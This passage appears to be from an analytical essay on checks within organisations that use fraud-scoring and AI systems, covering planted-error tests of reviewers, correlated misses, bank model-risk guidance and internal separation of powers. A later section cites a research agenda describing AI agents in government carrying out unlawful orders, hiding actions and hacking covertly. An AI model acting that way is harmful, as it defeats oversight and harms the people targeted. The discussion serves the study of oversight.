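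The same reasoning applies to a fraud model even if nobody takes bribes. Officials who approved the model before launch have reputations to protect, so they are poorly placed to lead an inquiry into the cases it wrongly flagged.

*Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* examines how investors reacted when the United States split its maritime regulator into two agencies. Investors treated the split as bad news for ocean carriers, as Laffont and Martimort's theory would predict. But this shows only what investors expected, and they may have disliked the split for other reasons, such as the cost of dealing with two agencies.

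Splitting oversight can also backfire. In a 1993 model by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, several officials control the same firm and each sets a bribe without regard to the others, so the total becomes excessive. Hiriart and colleagues reply that the model ignores what institutions can do to limit this competition. Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, finds separation optimal when the regulated projects are large, so a town council with one small scoring tool may gain less from it.

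Separation also achieves little if the testers share a bonus for launching the system. Separation that makes bribery harder can also make it harder to diagnose problems, since a tester who sees only error rates may need to read the complaints to understand what is causing the errors.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Even a reviewer who would never take a bribe may not bother to look. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. Bob can skip the counting if she pays him a flat wage, and a bonus for every mismatch doesn't solve the problem, because he can report one every night without counting.

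In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. He can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

Organisations already run tests like this. Rahman's examples include American airport security, which superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and congressional auditors, who made up complaints about unfair labour practices to see how the Department of Labor handled them. Employers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, include images whose quality they already know among the tasks. A benefits agency could similarly add files with known errors to its caseworkers' queues.

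Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer *c* in time and effort, a share *q* of the files contain planted errors, and passing one of those files costs the reviewer *L*. Suppose also that a careful check always finds the planted error and a careless one never does. Carelessness then saves *c* on every file but costs *qL* on average, so care pays when

$$qL \ge c$$

If reviewing a file costs $5 of effort (*c*) and 1% of files contain planted errors (*q*), the penalty for passing a planted error (*L*) must be at least $500. Over 1,000 files, a careless reviewer saves $5,000 of effort but passes about ten planted errors, and the $500 penalty for each cancels the saving.

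In Rahman's formal example, an owner pays Robinson to monitor a worker called Friday, and occasionally tells Friday in secret to shirk. If monitoring costs Robinson $1 and Friday shirks on instruction 1% of the time, Robinson earns $100 for correctly reporting shirking and about $1.01 for correctly reporting work. The payment for reporting shirking rises without limit as the secret tests become rarer, and Rahman concedes that real employers may not be able to pay so much.

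The smaller payment matters too, because without it Robinson could report shirking every time. Similarly, a caseworker could reject every file unread and never pass a planted error. The agency therefore also has to plant files it knows are sound and penalise anyone who rejects them.

The assumption about careful and careless checks is optimistic. If a careful check finds 80% of the planted errors and a careless one finds 20% by luck, taking care avoids the penalty for only 60% of planted errors, and *L* must rise to about $833. A conscientious reviewer would then lose about $1.67 a file in penalties for honest misses, which might drive good reviewers away.

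Even $500 is a lot to take from a caseworker for one mistake. Under the original assumptions, planting errors in 10% of the files would reduce the minimum penalty to $50. For 6,500 flags, the agency would need about 722 planted files instead of 66, which would add roughly $3,300 in reviewing time, plus the cost of making the files believable. This may be worth the money because managers are more likely to impose a small penalty than a large one.

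Rahman also uses the tests to answer the regress, in which Bob might find a shortcut and then a shortcut within the shortcut. If his reports remain equally informative whatever the staff do, Ann has no reason to care about the shortcuts, and if the reports become less informative, her tests can detect it. This is harder in a benefits agency, because staff can plant only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of. A caseworker whose tests all involve misread payslips may become very good at reading payslips but never ask whether the rule about them is lawful.

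The scheme also needs someone who will keep planting errors and penalize reviewers who miss them. Ann could save Bob's wage by lying about whether she had taken money, but Rahman assumes that she binds herself in advance. An agency head who wants quick fraud recoveries may plant very few errors, or excuse everyone who misses them. Strulovici points out that a corrupt deal between the principal and the person being monitored could undermine the scheme. Rahman accepts that Friday could also defeat it by telling Robinson about his secret instructions, much as caseworkers could warn one another about a suspicious file. An outside audit office could plant the errors instead, but it too would need a reason to keep doing so.

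### Two checks with the same blind spot

An agency that distrusts one reviewer may simply add another. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors. Let *p* be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$$

The first term is the share both reviewers would miss by chance, and the second is the extra share they miss because they tend to miss the same things. The results below are for the case where each reviewer misses 20%.

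| How the misses are related | Correlation | Errors both miss | Out of 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4% | 40 |
| Partly shared | 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| Second reviewer copies the first | 1 | 20% | 200 |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer misses 20% of all errors but 60% of those the first reviewer missed. A manager who tested each reviewer separately would see two respectable scores and would not detect this overlap.

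Reviewers can miss the same errors because they had the same training, rely on the same incomplete records, or see the software's score before they open the file. A second reviewer who can read the first one's verdict may just agree with it. Hiding that verdict costs almost nothing and probably helps more than hiring a third reviewer who can see the other two verdicts.

Reviewers from separate organisations can still make the same mistakes. For example, an outside firm that tests a fraud model with the vendor's own data may repeat the vendor's errors. Two colleagues who use different methods may catch each other's errors, but a manager can silence them more easily than an outside firm. An agency therefore needs reviewers who use different methods and answer to different people.

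Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through if each reviewer is less careful because the other is there. Suppose one careful reviewer working alone misses 20% of errors, but each of two reviewers misses 35%. If their misses are independent, about 12% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, nearly 24% do, which is more than the single reviewer would miss.

Planted errors can reveal how often two reviewers miss the same errors, if both receive the same files and neither sees the other's answers. With 722 planted errors and reviewers who each miss 20%, both should miss about 29 of the same errors if their misses are independent, and about 87 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

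## Dividing the work inside the organisation

An agency must divide up the work before it can have reviewers who use different methods and answer to different people. Running a fraud-scoring system involves at least seven powers, which the hypothetical benefits agency might assign as follows.

| Power | What the holder does | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose and threshold | Decides what the system looks for and which score leads to a flag | Policy director |
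| Building or buying | Chooses the data, the model or the vendor | Head of data science |
| Validating | Tests whether the system works for its purpose | Chief model tester |
| Approving | Allows, refuses or ends its use | Deputy head of the agency |
| Operating | Runs the system and acts on its flags | Fraud unit |
| Hearing complaints | Puts individual errors right and looks for patterns | Complaints office |
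| Auditing | Examines whether all the others followed the rules | Internal audit, reporting to the board |

Few agencies can assign a different manager to each of these seven powers, and a small council may have only two managers available. One person can hold some of the powers together without much harm, so the council needs to know which ones to keep separate.

### Which jobs to keep apart

Developers who validate their own model may report a better result than the agency will get, even if they are honest. Suppose they test the fraud model on the same claims they used to build it, and find that it wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. This figure is too low because the model has partly memorised those claims. A separate tester, using claims that were not used to build the model, would find the true rate of 5%. With 98,000 honest claims a year, the developers would expect 1,960 wrong flags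 and the agency would get 4,900. Good developers avoid this problem by setting some claims aside for testing, but they are still unlikely to question their own definition of fraud.

A policy director who both sets the threshold and approves the system can change the threshold without persuading anyone else. Suppose the director has promised savings and is behind target. Lowering the threshold would raise the share of fraud caught from 80% to 90%, but it would also raise the share of honest claims wrongly flagged from 5% to 10%. The agency would catch 200 more frauds and wrongly flag 4,900 more people, about 25 for every extra fraud caught. The savings report would include only the 200 extra frauds. A separate approver might still agree to the change, but could insist on seeing both numbers first.

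The fraud unit shouldn't handle complaints about its own flags. If one in ten of the 4,900 wrongly flagged claimants complains, the unit can settle the 490 complaints one at a time and report every case resolved. A complaints office with no stake in the flags is more likely to notice that 300 of the complainants have irregular earnings, and to tell the model tester.

Validation and audit also need different people, because part of the auditor's job is to check whether the testers did theirs. By contrast, the fraud unit can safely help build the system. Its staff know which questions on the claim form people misread, which the developers probably don't. A council with only two managers could have one build and run the system and the other handle approvals and complaints, and borrow a tester from a neighbouring council.

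American administrative law separates accusing from judging for similar reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an official who investigates or prosecutes a case for an agency may not help to decide it after a formal hearing. But the Act exempts agency heads, and in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the Supreme Court held that a hearing is not necessarily unfair because the same body investigates and judges the case. The benefits agency has the same gap at the top, since its head outranks the policy director, the tester and the approver.

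Under accountants' two-person rule, one employee authorises a payment and another makes or records it, so that neither can steal alone. Barings, a London bank, ignored the rule in Singapore, where Nick Leeson both made trades and ran the office that settled and recorded them. He hid losses of more than £800 million in an error account, and the bank collapsed in 1995. The rule is less useful when both employees make the same honest mistake.

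### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks have the most developed rules for dividing up this work. For 15 years the main American text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

The regulators built the guidance around effective challenge, which depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A bank could give reviewers an incentive to criticise models by separating them from the developers and tying their pay to the quality of their criticism. Reviewers also needed modelling skills and a good knowledge of the business. To have influence, they needed explicit authority to challenge developers and take their findings higher, and a boss senior enough to get problems fixed. The agency's chief model tester could have a doctorate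 in statistics and no stake in the launch, and still fail to get problems fixed because she ranks three grades below the director whose system she is criticising.

The regulators didn't expect the managers who use a model to criticise it enough. These managers question a model when it hurts their results, but are less likely to object to an error in their favour, and may even conclude from good results that the model is sound. A fraud unit judged by the money it recovers would be in the same position.

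Under SR 11-7, the business unit owned the model, answered for its performance and had to make sure it was validated. Risk-control staff managed the validation and could restrict the model's use. If the validators found serious faults, the bank was supposed to forbid the model or allow it only under tight limits until the faults were fixed, and to reject it if they were too severe to fix.

Validation had three parts, all of which would suit a fraud model. The testers first ask whether the design's data and assumptions fit its purpose. For example, they could change a claimant's earnings from regular to irregular, leave everything else the same, and see how far the score moves. Once the system is running, they keep checking that the incoming data are accurate and that nobody has altered the code without permission. They also count how often caseworkers overrule the system, because the regulators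 considered frequent overrides a sign that a model may need rebuilding. Finally, they compare the model's forecasts with what actually happened.

That comparison has to allow for chance. If the true rate of wrong flags is 5%, the testers should expect 4,900 among 98,000 honest claims, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{98{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 68$$

In about 19 years out of 20, the number should then fall between roughly 4,770 and 5,030. If investigators find 5,600 wrong flags, chance is a poor explanation, and the testers should look for a change in the claimants, the form or the software. (This assumes that the errors are independent. One employer that misreports its workers' pay could cause hundreds of wrong flags at once, so the real range is wider.)

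Software bought from a vendor is harder to test because the vendor may keep the code secret. The regulators still expected a bank to validate its own use of the product. The bank could ask the vendor for test results and known limitations, vary the inputs, and compare the outputs with those of other models and with its own customers' records. A benefits agency could likewise run a vendor's system on files it has already closed.

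A bank can have all of these arrangements and still get a bad result. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the risk of trades at its Chief Investment Office. According to the bank's own 2013 inquiry, the office had pressed for a quick decision, which may have made the reviewers readier to overlook flaws. The calculation ran through a series of spreadsheets, one of which divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, so the trades looked safer than they were. The bank lost about $6 billion on them that year. The reviewers were formally separate from the traders but lacked the influence to make a powerful office wait.

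### The 2026 rewrite

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. Both are titled *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, but the new guidance requires much less.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Validators' independence | Separate reporting lines can support it, but actions and outcomes show whether it exists | Validators need enough of it, but the quality of validation depends on rigour, not organisational structure |
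| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are lacking, with other controls | Possible if, for example, the business need is urgent, with other controls |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Risk covered | "Adverse consequences", including damage to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
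| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| If a bank doesn't comply | Examiners could object | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

(Agentic AI takes actions, such as moving money, as well as producing text.)

SR 26-2's new wording on organisational structure changes less than it seems. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, an article by the financial industry association ProSight, says that independence is becoming less about organisation charts and more about rigour, and that banks can defend using outside validators who have the expertise and authority to challenge developers. But in 2011 the regulators had already written that independence was not an end in itself, and had accepted that developers could do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed it critically. SR 26-2 still lists misaligned incentives between development and validation groups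 as a conflict of interest that banks should address.

The loss of enforceability matters more because regulators can no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, for example by skipping a validation. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely, but they may have to wait until the damage is larger.

The case for loosening the rules is mostly that compliance takes too much money and staff time. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks had invested heavily in validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. Industry feedback and the OCC's own comments indicated that the old guidance was being applied more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency had already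 told community banks in 2025 that they didn't have to validate every model annually. A small bank with one bought credit model and a risk team of four could easily spend weeks proving that nothing had changed since last year, when that time might be better spent on a new product. JPMorgan's experience also supports the regulators' view that keeping a validation unit separate doesn't make up for a lack of thoroughness.

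But structure is much easier to inspect than rigour. An examiner can find out in an afternoon who the validators report to, but has to repeat some of their tests to learn whether the tests were any good. The threat of criticism also gave validators some of their influence. A chief validator could once tell the board that examiners would object to an untested model, but now has to persuade the board that testing is worth the money. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop a wider set of recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

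The agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback for the change, but SR 26-2 contains no figures on the cost of validation or the errors it caught, so it is hard to know whether banks were wasting their money. Exempting smaller banks seems reasonable where they use few models, and SR 26-2 makes an exception for those with complex ones. Removing the criticism for large banks is harder to defend, since they can afford validation and their errors affect more people.

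The change is also bad for loan applicants, because adding the word "financial" to the definition of risk makes their losses easier to ignore. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which dealt directly with decisions about people. Fair-lending law still applies, but a bank cannot correct a discriminatory model until it discovers the discrimination.

### The gap left for generative and agentic AI

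The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these models are new and changing quickly, and they announced plans to ask for information about how banks use them. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of these models. A rule written for credit models might fit a chatbot badly, but American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves.

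By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies' exclusion (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure banks' systems operate safely.

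The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers the AI that banks use now, and its title follows a recent executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the government's name for the technology. The OCC suggests judging a system by what could go wrong and how much it can do unsupervised, rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. The framework includes sections on internal audit and independent challenge.

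However, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. Even the independence of their testing may vary with how they use the system. The framework gives examiners a good list of questions, but a bank that answers them badly breaks no rule in it.

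### Internal audit

Banks and many other organisations describe their internal checks using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The first line does the organisation's work and manages the risks that come with it. The second line provides expertise on risk and challenges the first line's handling of it. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports to the governing body. In the benefits agency, the fraud unit and the developers belong to the first line, the model testers to the second and the auditors to the third.

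A tester checks whether the fraud model works, while an auditor checks whether the agency has a sound way of testing its models and whether people follow it. Under SR 11-7, a bank's internal auditors checked that the list of models was complete and that validations were done on time. They also judged whether the validators had the objectivity, skill and standing to report faults. Auditors who had done some of the validation could not take part in assessing the whole framework. SR 26-2 keeps the distinction between the two jobs, but discusses internal audit only for banks that make it part of their model risk management.

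An auditor can discover a serious failure without understanding the model. Suppose the agency changed its threshold 20 times in two years, and the auditor finds that six of the changes took effect before the chief tester had reported on them. All six thresholds may have been sensible, but the agency couldn't have known that when it started using them. A clean audit also doesn't prove that the model is good. If the testers always finish on time but use only the vendor's data, an auditor who checks the dates will find nothing wrong.

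Internal auditing of algorithms owes much to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They borrowed methods from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where engineers list the ways a product could fail before anyone uses it. In their framework, a team from outside the product group decides what the audit should cover, maps the system and the people involved, collects the documents, tests the system, and then considers whether the remaining risks are acceptable. An internal team can do this before launch, using material that outsiders rarely see. Raji and her colleagues also acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, which makes it hard to remain objective.

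Bankers would call much of this work validation, because the team tests the product itself. An agency that calls it an "audit" might believe that one team covers both validation and audit, when nobody is checking whether that team does its own work properly.

Internal auditors also need to report to someone who isn't responsible for the system. A bank has a board, which at least in theory can overrule the chief executive. Many public agencies have no board, and their auditors may report to the official who promised the minister that the system would save money.

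### Approval before use

Testers and auditors can tell an agency what is wrong with a system, but someone still has to decide whether the agency may use it. Governments increasingly want an impact assessment before that decision. Canada, the European Union and the United States all have such rules, but they give very different people the power to refuse a system.

In Canada, federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score and an impact level from I to IV. Level I covers decisions with minor, easily reversed effects, and level IV covers those with very serious, irreversible effects. The assistant deputy minister who runs the programme is normally responsible for the assessment. The department must obtain a peer review from at least one qualified expert for a level II or III system, and from at least two for a level IV system. These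 experts may work for the government, a university or a contractor. The department's top civil servant must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

The level therefore determines who can refuse a system, and the department calculates the level from its own answers. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system with a score of 55% would be at level III, but the reduction takes it below the 50% boundary into level II, where it no longer needs the top civil servant's approval. This gives departments a good reason to add safeguards, but it also gives the people who want the system a reason to overstate them.

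Departments have to publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least look for generous answers. But departments had published only a few dozen by November 2025, when the Canadian government released its first register of federal AI, which listed more than 400 systems. Many of those systems don't need an assessment because they don't help to make decisions about anyone, but the public can't easily tell which of the others should have had one.

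Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, certain institutions must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It leaves out most private employers, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk. The institution must describe how it will use the system, who could be harmed, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to a national market surveillance authority.

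The institution doesn't need approval of the assessment from the authority, or from anyone else outside, before it starts using the system. Nobody has had to comply with the duty yet, because an EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it from its planned start in August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as benefits, credit and hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

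Memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025, requires American federal agencies to do five things for each high-impact use: test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train the staff and give people a way to appeal. The impact assessment must include a review by someone in the agency who wasn't directly involved in developing the system. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

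Each agency also has a chief AI officer, who is supposed to promote the use of AI as well as govern its risks. The officer can waive safeguards for a particular system after explaining in writing that the safeguards would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. This gives approval, one of the seven powers, to someone whose success depends partly on how much AI the agency adopts.

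After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported that some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their uses or were still finishing the work, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. The rule got some agencies to do the work, unlike the postponed European duty. But each agency decided for itself which uses were high-impact, so it could escape the requirements by reclassifying a use.

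OPM, the federal personnel office, has since encouraged a narrow reading of the category in hiring. In a memo, it advises that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably doesn't need the stricter safeguards (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). Such a tool could still matter a great deal, because the person who makes the decision may never see an applicant it ranks 300th.

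The Department of Homeland Security's new AI policy lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on prohibited uses, a provision that has alarmed experts (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). The National Archives, by contrast, lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to the National Law Review.

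Granting exemptions is in effect an eighth power, and whoever holds it can undo the work of the testers and the approver. Under SR 11-7, risk-control staff could let a bank use a model before validation was complete, but only temporarily and under controls such as a deadline for finishing the tests and limits on the model's use. An agency could adopt this sensible rule, so that its waivers expire unless someone other than the chief AI officer renews them.

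### Whether self-assessment is a check

An impact assessment gives an institution information, but an official still has to act on it. If an agency's fraud unit writes the assessment and its policy director signs it, the unit has the information and the director has the power to act. But if both want the system to launch and nobody else has to agree, the assessment documents the agency's decision without adding a check.

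Haim's *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers the best defence of internal governance, arguing that outside legal constraints affect agencies only at the margins. Courts review decisions sporadically and concentrate on individual errors, so they are badly placed to find systemic faults. Legislators can't specify in advance which safeguards will work. In the American disability benefits programme, repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to make decisions accurate enough, while the agency's own efforts were often more successful. Haim recommends that agencies continuously evaluate and update their systems, and pay attention to how staff use the results, instead of relying on a single assessment at the start.

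This argument is persuasive about accuracy and consistency, which an agency's leaders usually want too, but a good internal quality programme will also help an agency apply an unlawful rule consistently. Haim acknowledges that misaligned incentives and conflicting goals can hinder internal governance, and sees a role for outside law in requiring transparency and oversight within agencies.

Self-assessment can become part of a check if its writers have to convince someone who doesn't share their interest in launching the system. In the benefits agency, that could be a deputy head whose targets cover both wrong flags and savings, and who has to publish the reasons for approving a system against the tester's advice. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, would also require public approval.

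SR 11-7 contains a useful test of whether such an arrangement works. It says that validators can demonstrate their influence by pointing to cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of their findings. The same test can be applied to any agency that relies on impact assessments, by counting the systems it has refused, delayed or altered as a result.

Suppose an agency has assessed 40 systems and changed none of them. If one proposal in ten had a serious fault, the chance that all 40 were sound would be

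$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5%. It is much more likely that the assessors missed the faults or that nobody listened to them. There is an innocent explanation too, which is that the developers knew the assessment was coming and repaired or abandoned their weaker systems beforehand. An agency that wants credit for this should keep the early drafts.

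## Officials who can refuse, object or report

An agency's approval rules apply only to decisions that its leaders submit for approval. The officials who carry out orders can act as a check on those that leaders would rather keep quiet, though few rulebooks list this check. Any of these officials may refuse an order, ask a lawyer about it, work slowly or tell somebody outside the agency.

In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe and gave it to a congressional committee the next year. Many officials don't have a superior who backs them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, government lawyers warned of unlawful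 practices and their superiors ignored the warnings.

### Michaels's three rivals

American agencies write rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them, so they combine powers that Madison wanted to keep apart. In *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, Michaels (2015) argues that lawmakers and judges gradually rebuilt the separation inside the agencies by setting three groups against one another: the leaders whom the president appoints, the tenured civil service, and civil society, meaning the firms, campaign groups and individuals who comment on draft rules or take agencies to court. The appointed leaders have only a few years to deliver the president's programme, which tempts them to bypass slow legal requirements. Michaels considers these three rivals more dependable than Congress and the courts, which he describes as intervening but easily distracted.

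He argues that civil servants can resist partly because the law protects their jobs. One provision forbids agencies from punishing staff for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. Leaders also depend on civil servants, since appointees are too few, and often too inexperienced, to draft rules or run programmes. Finally, professional norms and the law give civil servants reasons to object. This arrangement is fairly recent. Around 1887, civil servants made up little more than a tenth of the federal workforce, and even they had no real job security. By the end of Truman's presidency in 1953, they made up over nine-tenths, and the law protected nearly all of them from dismissal at will.

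Shah's *Toward an Intra-Agency Separation of Powers* (2017) replies that the three groups don't resemble the branches of government closely enough. Each is less able than a branch to defend its powers against the others, civil servants and agency heads vary a great deal across the government, and civil society often has little leverage over officials. The first objection is the most serious, because Madison's rival branches can't abolish one another, whereas a president can remove some civil servants' tenure by order, as happened in 2026.

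Michaels also argues that leaders have to listen to civil servants because they can't run a programme without them. Automation may make leaders less dependent on them.

### Seipel's obedient bureaucrat

Before AI had displaced many federal officials, Seipel (2020) argued in *Robo-Bureaucrat and the Administrative Separation of Powers* that leaders decide what software does and can reprogram or replace it if it gets in their way. The remaining staff may become more compliant because they fear being replaced too. The public also loses influence, since people can't easily debate rules hidden in code. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a fraud-detection system called MiDAS, hoping to replace about 400 workers. The system falsely accused more than 34,000 people of fraud.

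Seipel wants Congress to make federal agencies bargain with staff unions before they adopt algorithmic decision systems. Under existing law, managers decide who does which work, and unions can negotiate over technology only if the agency chooses to. Seipel imagines a Labor Department system that picks employers to inspect, demands their payroll records, writes the inspectors' interview questions and decides whether each employer broke the law. The union could request the system's records and propose that the system only pick employers, leaving the rest to inspectors. If mediation failed, a panel of presidential appointees could impose terms. The process might take more than a year, during which the department generally couldn't use the system.

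Bargaining would teach the inspectors how the system is supposed to work, which would help them object later. But a union represents its members and has no duty to the people the system judges. Seipel suggests that the union might offer pay cuts as another way to save money, but it might equally accept a harmful fraud model in return for job guarantees. The panel is also a weakness because it would make the final decision on the system, and the president appoints both its members and the officials who want the system.

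Politics has since moved the other way. President Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at most federal agencies on national security grounds, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Unions ask for injunction restoring collective bargaining at Defense*. A Washington State bill close to Seipel's proposal failed in February 2026. In GeekWire's *AI bargaining bill returns as Washington lawmakers weigh new rules*, the union leader April Sims argues that without such a law, bargaining happens only after an employer has introduced the technology. The Association of Washington Cities replied that elected leaders should choose their own tools, and that cities already bargain over the effects on pay, hours and working conditions (AWC, *AI bargaining bill fails to advance out of the House*, 2026). The association was open to notifying affected staff and consulting them about generative AI, though this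 would not give them the power to stop its use.

### Four risks of an automated executive

Seipel's argument could extend much further with AI agents. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a 2026 research agenda by legal scholars that Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI published, describes four risks.

AI agents may carry out unlawful orders that people would resist. An official might refuse an order out of fear of prosecution under a later president or because the order is repugnant, but developers will probably build government AI agents to obey unless the law requires otherwise. These agents may also leak less than officials do, because developers will design them to protect government secrets. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people who knew about them spoke up.

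The third risk is that an agency could act against thousands of people in an afternoon, which may leave a court no time to stop it. Compensation from the federal government is hard to win afterwards. An early hint of this risk came when a small team used ChatGPT to help choose which American humanities grants to cancel. Finally, an agent can act online without revealing whom it works for, so if somebody hacks a politician's email, investigators may be unable to show that a government agent did it.

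The scholars don't want to keep AI out of government, and some would give it a large role. They accept that a president has good reasons to want a faster bureaucracy, and they leave open how much friction is worth preserving.

### One order in three agencies

Suppose a director at the hypothetical benefits agency orders a lower fraud threshold for a single district because its voters rejected the minister's party. The district has 5,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims, and 100 of those 5,000 are fraudulent. The agency flags 80 of those frauds and 245 honest claims at the old threshold. It flags 90 frauds and 490 honest claims at the new one, so 245 more innocent people come under suspicion in order to flag ten more frauds.

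The first version of the agency has 200 caseworkers and no model, and the threshold is an instruction about how many warning signs justify an investigation. In the second version, a model flags claims and ten caseworkers review the flags. The third has no caseworkers, and AI agents change the settings, review the flags and send the letters.

| | 200 caseworkers | Ten caseworkers and a model | No caseworkers |
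|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the order | The ten caseworkers who cover the district | The analyst who changes the setting | Only the director |
| Who can refuse | Each of the ten, for their own claims | The analyst, for the whole district | Nobody, unless developers built the agents to refuse |
| Who could prove it | Anyone who kept the instruction, and up to ten witnesses | The analyst, or anyone who can read the settings log | Anyone who can read the agents' logs and knows where to look |

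If each person who learns of the order has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of the ten caseworkers does so is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

or about 65%. In the second agency it is 10%, and in the third it is zero. The 65% assumes that the caseworkers decide independently. If they all fear the same manager, the true figure could be much closer to 10%.

The second agency's caseworkers are unlikely to notice anything, because they share the flags from the whole country and 255 extra flags a year give each of them about one more every two weeks. Flags rise by 78% in the district but only 4% nationally, so a tester would spot the increase only if someone had broken the figures down by district.

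If one of the ten caseworkers in the first agency refuses an order, the other nine can still carry out most of it. The analyst in the second agency can block the whole order, but the director can then ask another analyst, who will probably agree. Many people with a little power each may be a better safeguard than one person with a lot, mainly because it is harder to keep a secret from all of them.

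The automated agencies may do better in only one respect, which is proof of what the director ordered. Caseworkers may remember a spoken instruction differently, whereas a settings log can record the old threshold, the new one, the time and who changed it. The log helps only if the director can't edit it and someone has a reason to read it. Even a complete log may not prove what the director wanted if the order was vague. If the director tells an AI agent to "recover more money in the eastern district" and the agent chooses the threshold, the log will show that the agent made the change, and the director can deny having wanted it.

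### The case for obedience

Now suppose the director has good evidence that a gang is filing false claims in the district, and gives the same order. The order is lawful, and a caseworker who quietly ignores it protects the gang. Voters who elected the minister to reduce fraud can't dismiss that caseworker. Officials can also use their discretion to discriminate, as voter registrars in the American South did for decades when they used literacy tests to turn away Black citizens. A program that marked every test the same way would have made this harder.

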